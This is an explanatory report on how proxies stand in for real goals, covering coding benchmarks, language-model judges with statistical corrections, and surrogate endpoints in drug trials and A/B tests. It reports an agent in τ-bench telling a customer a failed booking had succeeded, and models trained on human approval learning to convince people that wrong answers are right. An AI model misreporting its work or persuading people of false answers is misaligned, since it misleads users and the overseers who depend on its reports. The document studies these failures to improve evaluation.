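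Several of the criteria address faults that METR's reviewers had found. To check that a model's own tests are meaningful, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the solution may change. When a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to it, which would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem. The developers also tried to pass each task with a deliberately bad solution, then checked whether the criteria wrongly rejected a valid but unusual one. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

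Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than the first version and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness. If a bug report mentions one piece of code and the same bug exists in a similar piece, for example, the model should fix both. Cognition published scores for eight models on this version and the previous one, 1.1:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
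|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

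A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the solutions cleared every blocker, because solutions with a blocker get zero and the rest can lose points for style. The score is not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. It also depends heavily on which tasks and criteria Cognition chose, since Kimi K3's score fell by more than half between versions of the benchmark although the model hadn't changed.

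FrontierCode is still a proxy. Its maintainers set the criteria in advance, and programs and a language model apply them, so a bad solution can pass if nobody foresaw its flaw. The benchmark can also be too demanding. On one task, Claude Opus 4.8 failed a blocker because it used a new logging function for only the first line of each multi-line warning. The program's output was the same either way, but the maintainer had a reason to object, because the model's version could break if someone later changed the function.

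Merge rates reflect real decisions rather than artificial grading, but they are harder to compare than benchmark scores. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects were more likely to merge changes by Claude than by Copilot, Cursor or Devin, though Claude's lead over Codex wasn't statistically significant. Developers choose which agent to use and what to ask of it, so an agent that gets easier tasks may have a higher merge rate without being better.

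### More code and more software

Merged code is itself a proxy for finished software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reports these results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

At the top of that range, developers produced 2.8 times as much coding activity but 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before. A likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and fix problems before a release, so faster coding moves the delay to those steps. Some of the extra activity may also have improved existing software without producing a separate release. Either way, a company that measured its gain from AI by counting code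 changes would overestimate how much more software it was delivering.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tested the link to benchmarks more directly. It used six changes to the models available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool: five upgrades and a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. People did not get more done when they had access to higher-scoring models, as they should have if benchmark scores predicted useful work. After the upgrades, the share of proposed changes that failed automated checks moved by only 0.3 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +2.0), so any improvement in that share was probably small.

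The Claude Code study's result doesn't contradict the large rise in coding activity that Demirer and colleagues found, because they measured the effect of using AI tools, while the Claude Code study compared one strong model with another. Developers may also respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks, which would hide an improvement in both the amount of work and the failure rate.

### Which decisions a benchmark can support

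Despite these problems, different benchmarks tend to give similar results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single common factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in language models' scores across standard benchmarks. The two versions of FrontierCode put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, a decision accuracy of 86% if we treat the newer version as the target. The top two models are the same in both, and three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth.

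Agreement among benchmarks is good evidence that they measure something real, but not that they measure usefulness. Benchmarks that all rely on hidden tests would agree even if they ignored code quality. In METR's study, GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last on time horizons based on the maintainers' judgments, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than Anthropic's models'.

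A developer choosing a coding model can safely use benchmarks to rule out the weakest candidates. A few bad tasks could not explain the 28-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0. The 0.4-point gap between Muse Wonder and SWE-2 is almost no help in choosing between them, especially as SWE-2 was three points ahead on the benchmark's previous version.

To choose between the last two candidates, the developer could give both the same 50 tasks from their own project and have colleagues review the results without knowing which model wrote them. If colleagues accept about half of each model's work, the difference between the acceptance rates has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points (less if the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks), so the trial can reveal only a large difference. It also measures each model's acceptance rate on the project, which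 the developer needs to decide how much human review to keep and can't get from the public ranking.

Without a trial of this kind, a benchmark score is a poor forecast of how many tasks a model will complete. In METR's study, the uncorrected acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test scores. If that ratio held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept between 27 and 40 of every 100 solutions at the first attempt. The ratio comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a score of 80% is not enough reason to expect maintainers to accept 80 of every 100 solutions.

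Safety decisions also depend on the level of the score. Lenient tests may lead a buyer to pay for a disappointing product, but in safety work the more dangerous error is often a score that is too low, because a team relying on overly strict tests may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to track risky capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs. For that purpose, a solution that works should count as a success even if no maintainer would merge it.

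## Can a model's ratings replace human ratings, and can a few human ratings correct them?

Colleagues can review 50 tasks once, but testing a new version every week requires thousands of judgments, and no automated test can grade an essay. Many developers therefore have a language model do the rating. Like a reward model, this judge is a proxy for human opinion, but it is usually an ordinary language model following written instructions.

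The method originated in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which describes two main ways to use a judge. In the first, the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 pairs for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. In the second, the judge scores one answer at a time. This requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes judges.

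Developers also use judges' verdicts to reward models during training and to filter synthetic training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). In those uses, a judge's errors affect the next model as well as the evaluation of the current one.

### Agreement with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. One test used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers by human experts. When the experts had a preference, the best model judges picked the same answer about 85% of the time.

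Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because two raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On MT-Bench, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51.

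Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.5 to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that experts called ties, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so much of the disagreement is probably about whether two answers are equally good. A judge can therefore be fairly good at picking the better answer when two clearly differ in quality, but much worse at recognizing ties.

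A judge that matches people's preferences may still be bad at spotting mistakes. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on every test. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have affected these results.

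### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when the questions were repeated, with a reliability of 0.99. Swapping the answers therefore reveals position bias that repeating the question misses, and averaging the two orders largely cancels it.

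The bias toward longer answers has apparently become much smaller. Research from 2023 found that longer answers had a large advantage, but Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one set of instructions. Length still mattered in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored answers one at a time. Adjusting its scores for answer length raised the share of system pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

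Less of the recent evidence concerns style and self-preference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite earlier findings that judges favour answers containing lists, whatever their quality, and overrate their own outputs. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge programs it had written itself. Even after calibration, its scores averaged 6.5 percentage points higher than the programs' test results. This comparison covers one model on one kind of task, and it doesn't separate self-preference from other reasons the calibration might not fit.

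### Agents that wrongly report success

Judges can also mistake a confident report for a successful result. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* using τ-bench, a customer service simulation. A program decides whether a run succeeded by comparing the final database with the correct one, but the judge saw only the transcript.

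A judge with general instructions passed nine of 52 failed runs. In one, the booking tool had returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge gave that run a high score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same judge passed 23 of 47 failed runs.

Quinn and colleagues then used runs with known outcomes to rewrite the judge's instructions automatically. The judge now had to look for evidence such as tool errors and unconfirmed orders, and it passed six of the 52 failed τ-bench runs and 22 of the 47 failed WebShop runs. The improvement on τ-bench came from only three runs, so it could easily be chance.

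The τ-bench results also show that an average can be nearly right when many individual verdicts are wrong. The general judge passed 11 of the 62 test runs, or 18%, close to the true success rate of 16%. But only two of those 11 runs had succeeded, and the judge failed the other eight successful runs. Its nine wrong passes and eight wrong fails nearly cancelled out. They might not cancel out with another agent, especially one that wrote more convincing final messages. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the database 84% of the time, despite having a kappa of zero.

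The agent and the judge were the same 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger judge would probably do better, but the danger remains wherever an agent's account of its work is easier to read than the evidence.

### Correcting the average

A developer can correct a judge's average rating without knowing what causes its errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining many model predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, the method is a form of an older technique from survey statistics.

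Suppose a developer wants the average rating that people would give a model's answers. Let $y$ be a person's rating of an answer and $f$ the judge's score after calibration, which converts raw scores into expected human ratings. The judge rates $N$ answers, and both the judge and a person rate another $n$ answers.

The first step is to average $f$ over the $N$ answers. With a large $N$ there is little chance error in this average, but it may still be biased. The second step is to find the residual, $r = y - f$, for each of the $n$ human-rated answers. The average residual estimates how far the judge's scores are from people's. The third step is to add the two averages:

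$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The expected value of this estimate is $E[f] + E[y] - E[f] = E[y]$, the average human rating, so the judge's bias cancels however large it is.

Because the two samples are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the residuals. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the total on each side of the estimate. With many judge ratings, the first term is small, so the precision depends mostly on the residuals. If the judge's scores are close to people's ratings, the residuals vary much less than those ratings do, and a small sample of human ratings is enough.

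Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the judge's average over 2,000 answers is 0.80. On 200 other answers, the judge averages 0.81 and people average 0.74, so the average residual is −0.07 and the corrected estimate is 0.73. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for human ratings, 0.24 for the judge's scores and 0.18 for the residuals, the interval is 0.73 ± 0.027. The 200 human ratings alone would give 0.74 ± 0.042. Getting the narrower interval from people alone would take about 470 ratings.

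The human-rated answers must be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If people rate only short answers, their residuals may not apply to long ones. The developer also shouldn't use the same human ratings to calibrate the judge and to compute the correction, because the residuals would then look too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on this separation. If there are too few ratings to set some aside, the developer can divide them into groups and compute each group's residuals using a calibration fitted to the other groups.

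The method corrects an average but not individual scores. If a developer uses the judge to pick the best of 100 answers, or as a reward in training, selection still favours answers that the judge overrates. To measure the resulting system properly, the developer needs new human ratings of its answers.

### How much money it saves

How much the correction saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the calibrated score and a human rating. If human ratings have variance $\sigma^2$, the calibrated score accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of it and the residual for the remaining $1-\rho^2$. The variance of the estimate is therefore

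$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a human rating costs 16 times as much as a judge's, and the developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings. Human ratings alone would cost 3,200 units. With the judge, the cost is $N + 16n$, and it is lowest when an extra unit of money would reduce the variance equally in either sample. That happens when $N/n = 4\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the cost relative to human ratings alone is then

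$$\left(\frac{\rho}{4}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)^2$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is $(0.2+0.6)^2 = 0.64$, so the judge saves 36%.

| Correlation | Judge ratings | Human ratings | Relative cost | Relative cost if the judge were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 396 | 172 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 512 | 96 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 476 | 58 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 418 | 34 | 30% | 10% |

Even if the model's ratings were free, the evaluation would still cost $1-\rho^2$ times as much as using human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, because people still have to measure whatever the model's ratings don't predict. If a human rating costs 16 times as much as a model rating, using a model with a correlation below about 0.47 makes the evaluation more expensive than using human ratings alone.

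The table leaves out the cost of having the judge score the human-rated answers. Including it reduces the saving from 36% to 33% at a correlation of 0.8, and from 70% to 69% at 0.95. A developer can recover the difference by having the judge score every answer and people rate a random subset. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, analyses this design and gets the same variance formula, with $N$ now counting all the answers.

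Kim gives an example with the same target of 200 human ratings, in which the judge accounts for 70% of the variance. The study needs 65 human ratings with 2,000 judge ratings, and would still need 60 with unlimited judge ratings. Once the study has 2,000 judge ratings, improving the judge would reduce the number of human ratings needed far more than running it on more answers would.

Correlation can also vary widely within one study. Kim cites a comparison of experts and language models on 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which a version of kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Collecting more human ratings where the judge is weak therefore makes sense. In Kim's calculations, this reduces the total number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the judge is much better on some aspects than others, but by only about 2% when the difference is moderate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*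 (2025) proposes buying the expensive rating only for answers where it is worth the cost.

All these plans need an estimate of $\rho$ from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates $\rho$, the interval will be wider than planned but still valid, so the developer can see that the study needs more ratings.

### When the model is better than its judge

Developers most want help evaluating their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues show that, in that case, a judge can rank the better of two models lower. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. One model answers those 84 and six more correctly, so its true score is 90. Its judged score is 94, because it also agrees with the judge on the ten questions that both get wrong. A better model answers the same 84 and twelve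 more correctly, so its true score is 96, but its judged score is only 88 because it loses a mark for each of the twelve questions that the judge got wrong and it got right.

With enough human or other trusted labels, the correction fixes the order, but using the judge doesn't greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues proved that, when each verdict is either right or wrong, no unbiased method can make $n$ trusted labels worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers. In that case, the judge can at best double the effective number of trusted labels, however many answers it scores.

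For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge fails all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones. Its verdicts are therefore also correct 90% of the time, yet half of its fails are mistakes. The correlation is 0.67, so each trusted label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 trusted labels alone. Agreement is high mostly because of easy cases, where the judge passes a right answer.

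If a human rating costs 16 times as much as a judge's, a judge at the limit of $\rho^2 = 0.5$ saves 22% of the cost. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on two benchmarks, with leading 2024 models as judges. It was usually less than a doubling, and often much less. The main exception was when the judges rated a far weaker model.

The bound doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a weak model can then judge a strong one accurately. Developers with enough data can also avoid the bound by training a specialized judge. But a general-purpose judge of a new model's answers to hard questions has neither advantage.

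### One calibration for several systems

So far, each system has needed its own human ratings. A developer comparing many systems would need fewer ratings if they could calibrate the judge once and reuse that calibration for all of them. This only works if the relation between judge scores and human ratings holds across systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing models is more fragile than evaluating one, because a correction may fit some models better than others.

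Landesberg and Narayan tested the idea on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered each prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1-nano scored every answer from 0 to 100. The expensive rater, which they call the oracle, was GPT-5.

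They used a small share of the first system's answers to fit a curve that predicts the oracle's rating from the judge's score and never falls as that score rises. They also drew 50 random samples to see how often a 95% confidence interval contained the oracle's true average. Intervals based on the raw judge scores never did. After calibration and correction, about 95% did, as they should. These figures exclude the misleading system.

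The raw intervals failed because they allowed only for chance. The raw averages were typically off by about 8 points out of 100, but chance moves an average of 5,000 answers by less than one point. More answers would have made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true values. The raw scores were still good for ranking, with 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order.

Landesberg and Narayan check whether the calibration holds for each new system by having the oracle rate a small sample of the system's answers. They then test whether the average residual, the oracle's rating minus the calibrated score, is zero. Three of the four new systems passed. The misleading system failed with an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated scores overrated it by an average of 31 points out of 100. When a system fails, they recommend not reporting an absolute score for it, and either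 recalibrating for that system or using only the oracle's ratings.

An error of 31 points is easy to catch. With 100 ratings and a residual standard deviation of 18 points, the average residual has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the test would often miss an error of 3 points, which could be larger than the difference between two good systems. A system can also pass because the judge overrates some groups of its answers and underrates others, and these errors cancel in the average.

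### Why a better system can look worse than it is

A calibration done on one system can be wrong for another, even if the judge has the same error rates on every system. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and the developer calibrates it on a system whose answers are good 60% of the time. In that sample, 82% of the answers that passed are good, and so are 18% of those that failed.

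Now suppose 80% of a new system's answers are good. The judge passes 78% of them, and the old calibration estimates that $0.78 \times 0.82 + 0.22 \times 0.18$, or about 68%, are good. The true improvement of 20 points looks like 8 because the calibration assumes that a passing answer is as likely to be bad as before, even though the new system produces fewer bad answers.

One alternative uses the judge's two pass rates directly:

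$$\text{share of good answers} = \frac{\text{overall pass rate} - \text{pass rate for bad answers}}{\text{pass rate for good answers} - \text{pass rate for bad answers}}$$

For the new system this is $(0.78-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.80$, the true value. But dividing by 0.6 also magnifies chance errors, and the magnification increases as the judge gets worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

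Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of answers. When the calibration sample resembled the test sample, their calibrated method gave intervals of ±1.5 points, and the method based on pass rates gave ±13.6. When they reduced the share of positive cases in the calibration sample from about 51% to 30%, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, while the estimate based on pass rates had almost no bias. But the second method assumes that the pass rates are the same for every system, and they would differ for a system that writes more persuasive wrong answers. New ratings of the new system's own answers protect against both problems.

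### Where the 14-fold saving comes from

Landesberg and Narayan report that their method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly at one fourteenth of the cost. This result measures something different from the savings of 36% or 70% and the bound of Dorner and colleagues, so it need not conflict with them.

With 5,000 prompts and five systems, the oracle would have to rate 25,000 answers, which would cost $55.00. The cheaper method uses the oracle for only 5% of one system's answers. Those 250 ratings cost $0.55 and 25,000 judge scores cost $3.50, so the total is $4.05, a 13.6-fold saving. With only one system, the saving would be 8.8-fold, because the cost of calibration would not be spread across several systems.

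The $4.05 doesn't include the checks for transport, for which Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 oracle ratings per system. Checking the other four systems would add $0.44 to $1.76 and reduce the saving to between 12-fold and 9-fold.

More importantly, the 25,000 oracle ratings measure each system much more precisely than the 250 ratings combined with the judge's scores. A developer who only needs to rank five fairly different systems could also have saved money by getting fewer oracle ratings and no judge scores. The calculation with a price ratio of 16 holds precision fixed, so it is the better guide to what the judge itself contributes.

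The main experiment had no human raters. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and had identical instructions, so they may share errors that human raters wouldn't make. The experiment shows that the statistics work and that a cheap model can predict an expensive one's ratings, but not how well either model would predict human ratings.

### Are human ratings the target?

Human ratings also contain errors. METR found that project maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written code that their projects had already merged. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so they don't bias the corrected estimate, but they limit how many human ratings a model judge can save.

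Suppose two people's ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.6. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all raters would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, with one person's ratings, because nothing can predict that person's random error. For a judge to reach the 0.95 that saves 70%, the raters would have to correlate with each other at 0.90 or more. That much agreement may be realistic for checking facts, but less so for rating essays.

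Errors that raters share are more serious because averaging doesn't cancel them. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human approval raised approval more than correctness. The models had become better at convincing people that their answers were right, including when the answers were wrong.

None of the corrections would detect this. Suppose, with made-up numbers, training raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 62% and the share that people approve from 65% to 75%. If the raters in the small human sample record approval, the corrected estimate will be close to 75%, with a valid confidence interval. The residual test will also pass, as long as the judge's scores rise along with people's approval. More human ratings would only narrow the interval around 75%.

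If the target is correctness, the small sample has to measure correctness. The formulas work for any trusted measurement, so $y$ could be the verdict of an expert with plenty of time, or a check of what an agent did. Ordinary human raters could then serve as the proxy in place of the model judge. Dorner and colleagues note that their bound also covers crowdworkers, whose labels save little if the workers are less accurate than the model they are rating.

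Better measurements cost more, which makes a good judge more useful. If an expert's check costs 100 times as much as a judge's score and the correlation is still 0.8, the judge saves 54% instead of 36%. But the correlation has to be with the expert's verdicts, and it may be much lower than the correlation with ordinary ratings. On τ-bench, the general judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.03 with the true outcomes, so a developer evaluating that agent should spend the whole budget on checking the database.

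## What do past experiments show about whether a proxy will work in the next one?

An organisation that has made many changes, measuring both the proxy and the target each time, can check whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised the target. Medical statisticians were the first to formalise this check, because they wanted to know when a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint is good evidence of its effect on the patient. A surrogate endpoint is an early or cheap outcome, such as tumour size, that many drug trials measure because it would take years to find out how long patients live.

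### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of the drugs on survivors with mild symptoms or none. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the design, explains that patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

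The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, caused two thirds of the deaths. The researchers stopped testing both drugs early and later dropped the third, moricizine, because it also increased deaths.

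*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then wrongly applied CAST's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Evidence that a proxy fails can be as hard to apply to a new setting as evidence that it works.

### The surrogate paradox

CAST is a well-known example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change harms the target even though it improves the proxy and the proxy is positively related to the target. The made-up numbers below show how this can happen with 1,000 patients in each group.

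| Group | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 patients, 2% die | 500 patients, 6% die | 40 |
| Drug | 900 patients, 7% die | 100 patients, 11% die | 74 |

Patients with few extra beats are less likely to die in both groups, and the drug gives more patients few extra beats. The placebo death rates alone would suggest that the drug reduces deaths to 24 (2% of 900 plus 6% of 100). But the drug also harms patients in some other way, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

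The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. Suppose a new feed leads 80 users to click one more time each, though they gain nothing from clicking. It also leads 20 other users, who gain one unit of benefit per click, to click two fewer times each. Total clicks rise by 40, but total benefit falls by 40.

A surrogate can also fail to predict a benefit. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of aducanumab, which American regulators approved because it reduced visible plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Later results showed no effect on how patients fared. The regulators also approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it did reduce deaths from heart disease.

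### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. Once we know a patient's surrogate value $S$, the treatment $T$ should tell us nothing more about the outcome $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The drug in the table fails this test. Among patients with few extra beats, 2% of those on the placebo die, compared with 7% of those on the drug. If the drug affected deaths only through the extra beats, both figures would be 2%.

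Few surrogates can meet this criterion. It rules out any effect that bypasses the surrogate, including effects through something nobody measured (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*).

It is also hard to test. Patients who have few extra heartbeats on a placebo would have few anyway, but some patients who have few on the drug would have many without it, and their hearts may be more damaged. Comparing these two groups therefore loses the protection of random assignment. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) describes this weakness in methods that adjust for the surrogate. Even if a surrogate passes, the result applies only to the treatment tested.

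### Comparing whole experiments

Later statisticians avoided some of these problems by comparing whole trials. This requires distinguishing individual-level association, where patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, from trial-level association, where treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, note that individual-level estimates are often large, while trial-level estimates tend to fall short of the usual thresholds.

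The same distinction applies to software. People who open an app every day may be more likely to renew their subscription because they like the app. Getting people to open it more often, such as by sending extra notifications, won't necessarily increase renewals.

To test the trial-level association, we need several past experiments that measured both effects. Suppose a company has run six A/B tests. In each, it showed a new version of its product to one random group of users and the old version to another.

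| Experiment | Effect on proxy | Effect on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 |

We plot each experiment as a point and fit a straight line, which here is

$$\text{target effect} = -0.80 + 0.59 \times \text{proxy effect}$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target effects that the line accounts for. It equals the squared covariance of the proxy and target effects divided by the product of their variances, which is 0.81 here.

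The line also predicts the target gain in the next experiment. For a proxy gain of 3, the predicted target gain is about 1, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.8 to 2.7, and there is about a 10% chance that the change harms the target. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest proxy gain for which the whole interval is above zero. In this example it is about 4.4, although the predicted target gain is already zero at a proxy gain of 1.4 and positive above that. With 30 experiments and the same scatter around the line, the threshold would fall to about 3.4.

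An $R^2$ estimated from six experiments is very uncertain, and the 95% interval for this one runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Ge and colleagues describe a team seeking approval for a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The team would count the surrogate as fully validated only if one of its two $R^2$ estimates was above 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6, and the other was at least 0.7. Regulators have not published a threshold.

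Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials with a yes-or-no surrogate for survival time. When the true $R^2$ was 0.95, two of the three methods tested underestimated it by about 0.25 on average, so an excellent surrogate could easily miss a threshold of 0.8. When the true $R^2$ was 0.30, they overestimated it by about 0.1.

The method also assumes that the next experiment resembles the past ones. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, assume that the past trials are a random sample from the population of trials to which the conclusion will apply. In their study of COVID-19 vaccines, that population was all the late-stage trials that could have taken place in 2020 and 2021. Antibody levels might be a good surrogate in those trials but a poor one for a vaccine that works differently or faces a new variant.

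### When both estimates share the same noise

Each experiment's effects are estimates from a sample of users, although we have treated them as exact so far. If the company measures the proxy and the target on the same users, the chance errors in the two estimates are usually correlated.

Suppose a company divides its users at random into two groups and gives both the same product. One group's users will be slightly more enthusiastic by chance, so that group will probably have both more clicks and more renewals. If the company repeats this many times and plots the difference in renewals against the difference in clicks, the points will slope upwards even though nothing it did had any effect.

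The observed covariance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{covariance of true effects} + \text{covariance of chance errors}$$

Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the target each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, while the chance errors each have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The observed covariance is $0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8$ and each observed variance is 3, so the observed correlation is 0.6, which makes a nearly useless proxy look fairly good. If the errors were less correlated than the true effects, they would make the proxy look worse than it is.

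Bibaut, Ejdemyr and colleagues at Netflix found in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) that this bias can be large when the true effects are weak, even with many experiments. One remedy is to estimate the errors' variances and covariance from individual users' data and subtract them. In the example, this leaves a covariance of $1.8 - 1.6 = 0.2$ and variances of $3 - 2 = 1$, which gives the true correlation of 0.2. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the treatment's effect on the proxy in one half and on the target in the other. The errors are then unrelated and add nothing to the covariance, but they still inflate the variances, which pulls the correlation toward zero.

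A better estimate of the correlation doesn't always lead to a better choice of proxy. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. In one of its examples, the true effects on two candidates, A and B, have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the true effect on the target. Errors in the measured effects add 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the errors' share correctly reduces A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few experiments. To rank A first as reliably as before, the company would need 16 times as many experiments.

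In simulations based on the Zalando data, ranking the candidates without any correction put 82% of pairs in the right order. Two methods that removed all of the shared error ordered 73% and 64% of pairs correctly. Correcting only for noise in the proxy's own effect worked best, at 85%. The shared error helped because proxies closely related to the target among customers also tended to respond to changes in the same way as the target.

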